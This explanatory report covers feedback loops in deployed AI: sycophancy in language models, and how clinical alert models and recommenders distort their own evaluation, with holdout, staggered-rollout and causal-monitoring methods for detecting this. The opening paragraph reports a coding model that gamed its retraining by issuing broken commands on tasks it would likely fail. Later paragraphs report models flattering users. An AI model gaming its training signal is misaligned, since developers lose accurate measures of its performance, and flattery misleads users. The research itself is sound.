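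Users can also resist being changed. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming software, retrains its coding model on users' responses as often as every five hours. The model learned to cheat by issuing broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because the company was discarding those examples instead of counting them as failures. This exploited the scoring system but didn't change the programmers. Jackson and colleagues argue that people who need working code are harder to fool than a simulation. That is plausible for code, which a programmer can run, but less plausible for marriage advice, which is harder to test.

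Two studies from late 2026 question whether feedback is the main source of flattery. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open language models after each stage of training. After training on example answers but before any training on preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the flattery scores they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier evidence on models without any such training is conflicting.

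Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the preferences themselves in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In three large datasets, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but much of this difference came from cases where agreeing was appropriate. Giving a model a profile of the user just before the question had a clearer effect, raising inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models without further training.

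These results weaken the simple explanation that models flatter because people reward flattery, but they are less reassuring about live ratings. The models that Yang and colleagues tested had at most 8 billion parameters and learned from prepared datasets, while OpenAI was using people's reactions during their own conversations. In data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues took from an open website where real users vote on replies, the difference in favour of agreeable replies was 23.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, compared with −2.3 in a dataset from recruited annotators.

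Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, by using it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to bring out harmful answers. The replies it picked were about as harmful as the replies in general, so it neither encouraged harmful replies much nor prevented them. They also found that risky conversations became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether users had changed, had become more open about their troubles, or different people had started using Claude.

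A common suggestion is to train on longer-term results. In its first statement about the withdrawn update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and Sharma and colleagues recommend research on training with long-term outcomes. This could correct for flattery that users like at first but find disappointing a month later. But it would also reward a system for any effect it has on users during that month, which short-term training does not do. The danger is greatest if the long-term measure is the user's own satisfaction or continued use, because the system can raise both by changing the user. A measure that someone else can check, such as whether a student passes an exam, is harder to raise by changing what the student wants.

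## How can operators tell a shift they caused from one they did not?

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would deteriorate under its usual care. A new warning model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, and prompt treatment prevents 40 of the 80 from deteriorating. The hospital's records now show 60 patients who deteriorated, 40 of whom were flagged. The model's measured sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients that it flagged, is therefore 67%, down from 80% in testing, although the model is as good as before.

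Retraining on these records can harm patients. Under usual care, 40% of the flagged patients would have deteriorated, but only 20% did, so the new model learns to predict a 20% risk for patients with the same warning signs. If doctors get an alert only when the predicted risk is above 30%, the new model won't flag these patients. They will go back to usual care, and 40 more of them will deteriorate.

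Retraining can also settle on scores that lead to poor treatment decisions. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, where higher scores lead to more treatment. A score of 30% could then be stable, because it leads to moderate treatment, which brings the risk to 30%. The score is accurate, but the patient gets milder treatment than their untreated risk calls for.

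A self-fulfilling prediction can become more extreme with retraining. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model predicts 9% for a group of transplant patients, who therefore don't get ECMO and die. After retraining on data that includes these deaths, the model predicts 0% for the same group.

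Ordinary monitoring detects changes like these but doesn't identify their cause. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes testing whether a model still performs as well as it did before deployment, and whether it meets a fixed minimum. With enough patients, the warning model would fail the first test because its alerts prevent some of the outcomes it predicts, so those predictions are counted as errors.

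The cause of a shift is harder to identify in real cases. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) followed a model that predicts death after surgery and found that it ranked patients slightly less well than in the original tests. The original data had included outpatients, while the new data covered inpatients, and clinicians had acted on some of the predictions. Either difference could explain the drop. A model may also have been weaker than its developers reported, as *Progress in sepsis prediction models* suggests of some deployed sepsis warning systems.

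An outside cause is more plausible in the case of early loan repayment. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitored models that predict early repayment, using data from 2004 to 2025 that included periods of rising interest rates and of refinancing. The alarm for the overall number of early repayments went off in January 2018, both for a maintained model and for a version frozen in 2015. Interest rates are an obvious possible cause, but the lender's own decisions could have set off the same alarm by changing how many people repaid early.

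### Withholding the system at random

A hospital can measure the effect of its model's alerts by withholding them from a random group of patients, called a holdout. The model still scores these patients, but nobody sees the scores. If 10% of the holdout deteriorates and only 6% of the other patients do, the alerts are preventing deterioration in 4% of patients. If the model flagged 80% of cases before the alerts began and still flags 80% in the holdout, its accuracy hasn't changed. A drop in the holdout's figures since last year would point to an outside cause. The hospital has to log each patient's group, score (even if hidden), treatment and outcome.

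Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose retraining on the holdout alone, so that the new model predicts risk under usual care. Flagged patients whom doctors chose not to treat can't replace a holdout, since doctors may have left them untreated because they looked healthier.

A larger holdout gives a more accurate model but leaves more people without alerts. If n is the size of the holdout and N the total number of patients, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

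k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and k₂(n) the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n people. If k₁ is 1 and k₂(n) is 100/n, the best holdout is √(100N). That is about 3,200 people out of 100,000, or 3.2%, but only 0.3% of 10 million. They prove that, when risks drift over time and a score's benefit depends on its accuracy, the cost of never updating or of retraining on everyone grows at least in proportion to the population. With a well-chosen holdout and more frequent updates, it grows more slowly.

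Measuring sensitivity with a standard error of four percentage points takes a holdout with about 100 events. In the hospital example, alerts would have prevented 40 of those events.

A holdout can also become contaminated. Doctors who see the alerts every day may learn what triggers them and start treating similar patients in the holdout. The hospital can reduce this by randomising whole wards or medical teams instead of individual patients.

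Even a randomised comparison can be misleading if patients leave the hospital. If alerts lead doctors to transfer 20 patients to a specialist hospital with separate records, and all 20 deteriorate there, the alerts will seem to have prevented 20 events. The hospital therefore has to follow patients wherever they go and count them in the group it first assigned them to.

### Staggered deployment

An operator that wants everyone to have the system eventually can introduce it at different sites at different times. Suppose hospital A switches the alerts on in January and hospital B in July. Between autumn and spring, monthly events fall from 100 to 70 at A and from 100 to 90 at B. If A would otherwise have followed the same trend as B, the alerts caused 20 of the 30-event drop at A, and something else, perhaps a mild flu season, caused the other 10.

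Choosing at random the order in which sites switch the system on makes that assumption safer, especially with many sites. The operator has to record when each site switched it on, how much staff used it, and outcomes before and after. The comparison fails if hospital A also changed its staffing in January, or if patients moved between the hospitals because of the alerts. It also stops working once every site has the system, so operators can't use it to explain a drop in accuracy two years later.

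*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers in Wales used a randomised staggered design to study a model that predicts emergency hospital admissions. The trial measured effects on patients and health service use, which checking the model's accuracy would have missed.

### When withholding alerts is unacceptable

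Chislett and colleagues compare two real systems. SPARRA, used in Scotland, estimates a person's risk of an emergency admission over the next year. Family doctors receive the scores monthly and consider them along with many other factors, so withholding some scores is unlikely to cause immediate or serious harm. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for sepsis, which can kill quickly. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout there a gross violation of research ethics even with consent, because the patients are too vulnerable to consent freely.

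Asking for volunteers doesn't solve the problem in milder cases either, because people who volunteer may differ from other patients, and a model trained on them may serve everyone else worse. Randomising by clinic gives all patients at one clinic the same care, but care then differs between clinics.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that avoiding a holdout can also be unethical, because a badly updated model harms the whole population. This argument is strongest for systems like SPARRA. For sepsis alerts, using a holdout and avoiding one both carry more risk, since missing alerts and wrong alerts can each cause deaths, and effective treatment distorts the records most.

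A hospital could run a staggered trial of the alerts before anyone knows whether they help, then rely on causal methods once the alerts are part of normal care. It could also limit randomisation to cases where doctors are unsure which treatment is better. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment, so that a successful treatment doesn't count as a wrong prediction. These models need either randomised data or very good records of why doctors treated each patient.

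### Adding back the events that treatment prevented

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, correct the accuracy figures without a holdout. In whole numbers, their formula for sensitivity is

1 − unflagged events / (recorded events + prevented events).

For the hospital, this gives 1 − 20/(60 + 40) = 80%, which is the correct figure.

The hospital has to calculate the number of prevented events from an estimate of how well the treatment works. Suppose doctors treated 40 of every 1,000 patients before the model and 200 with it, and treatment prevents an event in 25% of the people who get it. The 160 extra treatments then prevent 40 events. If the hospital wrongly estimated the benefit at 15%, it would count only 24, and the corrected sensitivity would be 76%, still much closer to the correct 80% than the uncorrected 67% is. The error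 has a larger effect on the share of flagged patients who would have deteriorated, which would come out at 32% instead of 40%.

In simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones, even when a new laboratory test also prompted extra treatment. Without the correction, a 16-point rise in the treatment rate produced errors of about 40% in sensitivity. The method requires a yes-or-no outcome, one prediction per patient, and a model that influences doctors only through its alerts. The estimate of the treatment's benefit must also account for everything that affects both who gets treated and who deteriorates, and Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether it does.

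### Monitoring with causal assumptions

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) studies how to raise an alarm quickly when a model really gets worse. Its example is a model that predicts a patient's risk of returning to hospital within 30 days, with and without a follow-up appointment. Suppose the model predicts 60% without an appointment and 30% with one. If 100 such patients get appointments and 30 return, the 30% prediction was right, but a monitor that compared the outcome with the 60% prediction would report a large error.

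They compare three things to monitor, each with ordinary records or with randomly assigned appointments.

| What the monitor checks | Assumptions with random appointments | Assumptions with ordinary records |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model's yes and no predictions are right on average | Every kind of patient has some chance of each option | The same, and the records include everything that affects both the choice of option and the outcome |
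| The same, within chosen groups of patients | The same as above | The same as above |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any group | None | The records include everything that affects both the choice of option and the outcome |

Each procedure adds up the model's errors beyond a tolerated level and raises an alarm when the sum crosses a limit. The first two use inverse-probability weighting, as in the correction for patrols. With ordinary records, they need a preliminary period to learn how doctors respond to the model. The third procedure needs neither the weighting nor the preliminary period.

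In 12 simulated settings, the check for extreme predictions was consistently the most powerful of the methods that accounted for appointments. A naive monitor was fastest when the change affected all patients, but this was partly because the model's effect on treatment had already lowered the model's apparent accuracy. In some other settings, the naive monitor was among the slowest. Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected patients with appointments, but slowed it when the change affected those without, because it left fewer patients in that group.

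Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for extreme predictions in ordinary records would be reasonable for this hospital. But the alarm doesn't correspond to a familiar measure of accuracy, and it may go off because the model was poorly calibrated from the start. The simulations also cover only the model's effect on treatment. Feng and colleagues list other ways a model can distort its own evaluation, for example when patients leave the hospital system because they distrust it, and these need separate corrections.

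Few hospitals may be ready to tell these shifts apart. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026), American and European regulators urge continued monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline in a model's performance, and many health systems lack the expertise and equipment for routine checks.

### Making predictions by a pattern

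Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2025), introduce a detector called CB-PDD, short for CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection. It looks for changes in which cases arrive, and works as follows:

1. The operator replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern. For a feature between −1 and 1, it might predict class 0 for every case below zero and class 1 for every case above.
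2. After a fixed number of cases, normally 1,000, it swaps the two predictions, and it keeps swapping them.
3. Within each period, it compares the first 100 cases with the last 100 to see which kinds of case have become more common.
4. A statistical test compares the changes for cases that the pattern classified correctly with those for cases it got wrong.

An outside trend is unlikely to change direction every time the operator swaps the predictions, so a consistent difference in the data after each swap suggests that the predictions are causing the shift. To check this, the operator has to log every prediction, each case's true class and the order in which cases arrived.

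The researchers tested CB-PDD on streams of 100,000 simulated cases in which a correct prediction made similar cases more common. Longer periods made feedback easier to detect. Sudden outside changes did little damage unless they came more often than the swaps. False alarms occurred in up to 20% of runs, far above the test's nominal rate of 1%. The researchers also added artificial feedback to three real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect on the water-quality and loan data, except when the feedback was very weak. It failed on the credit-card data, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent.

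A standard detector that monitors a model's error rate missed the feedback every time, because the feedback didn't raise the error rate. Another, which monitors the incoming data, often detected a shift but couldn't identify its cause. CB-PDD works poorly once a real model has brought the population to a stable state, because there is no further shift to detect. It also requires deliberate mistakes. A shop might accept these in a small share of its product recommendations, but a hospital couldn't alternate its sepsis alerts this way.

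Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a simpler test of whether predictions change outcomes. Before deploying a model, the operator assigns predictions by coin toss, acts on them, and compares the outcomes of the two groups. By their formula, distinguishing outcome rates of 10% and 20% takes about 98 people per group, while distinguishing 10% from 11% takes about 7,200. Groups of these sizes would reveal the difference only about half the time, so a dependable test needs roughly twice as many people.

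Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on real data from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's data but not in the women's. The effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000 from the men's data. The test can also miss effects that cancel out, as when a prediction helps half the people and harms the other half, and they haven't yet adapted it to outcomes that take a long time to appear.

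### Estimating effects without an experiment

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022) point out in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* that outside researchers usually can't run experiments on a platform, and that platforms' own experiments have been criticized for lacking oversight and user consent. Ordinary records are hard to use instead because, as Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) explain in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, a model's predictions usually depend entirely on the recorded features. Two people with the same features therefore get the same prediction, so comparing them can't show what effect the prediction had.

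*Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) avoids this problem by following people over time. Suppose two viewers each watched five hours of cooking videos last week. The week before that, the first had watched ten hours because of a holiday, and the second had watched two hours. The recommender gives some weight to its earlier recommendations, so this week it shows the first viewer six more cooking videos than the second. If the first viewer then watches 0.6 hours more than the second, each extra recommendation adds about 0.1 hours.

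In their model, xₜ is what a person watches in week t and uₜ is what the platform then recommends:

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + ξₜ

uₜ = h(xₜ) + r(uₜ₋₁).

The term ξₜ stands for chance events such as the holiday, and g is the effect the researcher wants to find. Cheng and colleagues prove that the researcher can determine g from the records if such events strongly influence viewing in two consecutive weeks and the platform's recommendations respond to them. If all the relationships are linear, one such week can be enough, provided that the researcher observes people for longer. The researcher needs weekly records of each person's viewing and recommendations, and of anything else that influences both.

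The comparison doesn't work if the recommender uses only last week's viewing, because both viewers would then get the same recommendations. It also gives the wrong result if the holiday two weeks ago still affects viewing directly, or if chance events persist. During a month-long football tournament, for example, people would watch more football each week even if the platform recommended nothing.

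In a simulation with 2,000 users and 1,000 items, Cheng and colleagues estimated the average rating one user would give if the system recommended a particular topic. For a recommender that kept updating, the estimate was 4.74 out of 5, close to the true value of about 4.76. The estimate was less accurate for a recommender that stayed fixed. The simulated user's ratings depended on the last three recommendations, but an analysis that used only the latest round worked better than one that used three, because many of the possible three-round histories never occurred in the data.

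People who leave can distort these estimates too. Suppose 80 viewers watch cooking videos for five hours a week and 20 watch for one hour, an average of 4.2 hours. The platform recommends more cooking, and the 20 leave. The average among the remaining viewers rises to 5 hours, although nobody is watching more. Counting the 20 as watching zero hours gives the correct result, a fall to 4 hours, but an outside researcher can do this only if the platform's data still include the people who left.
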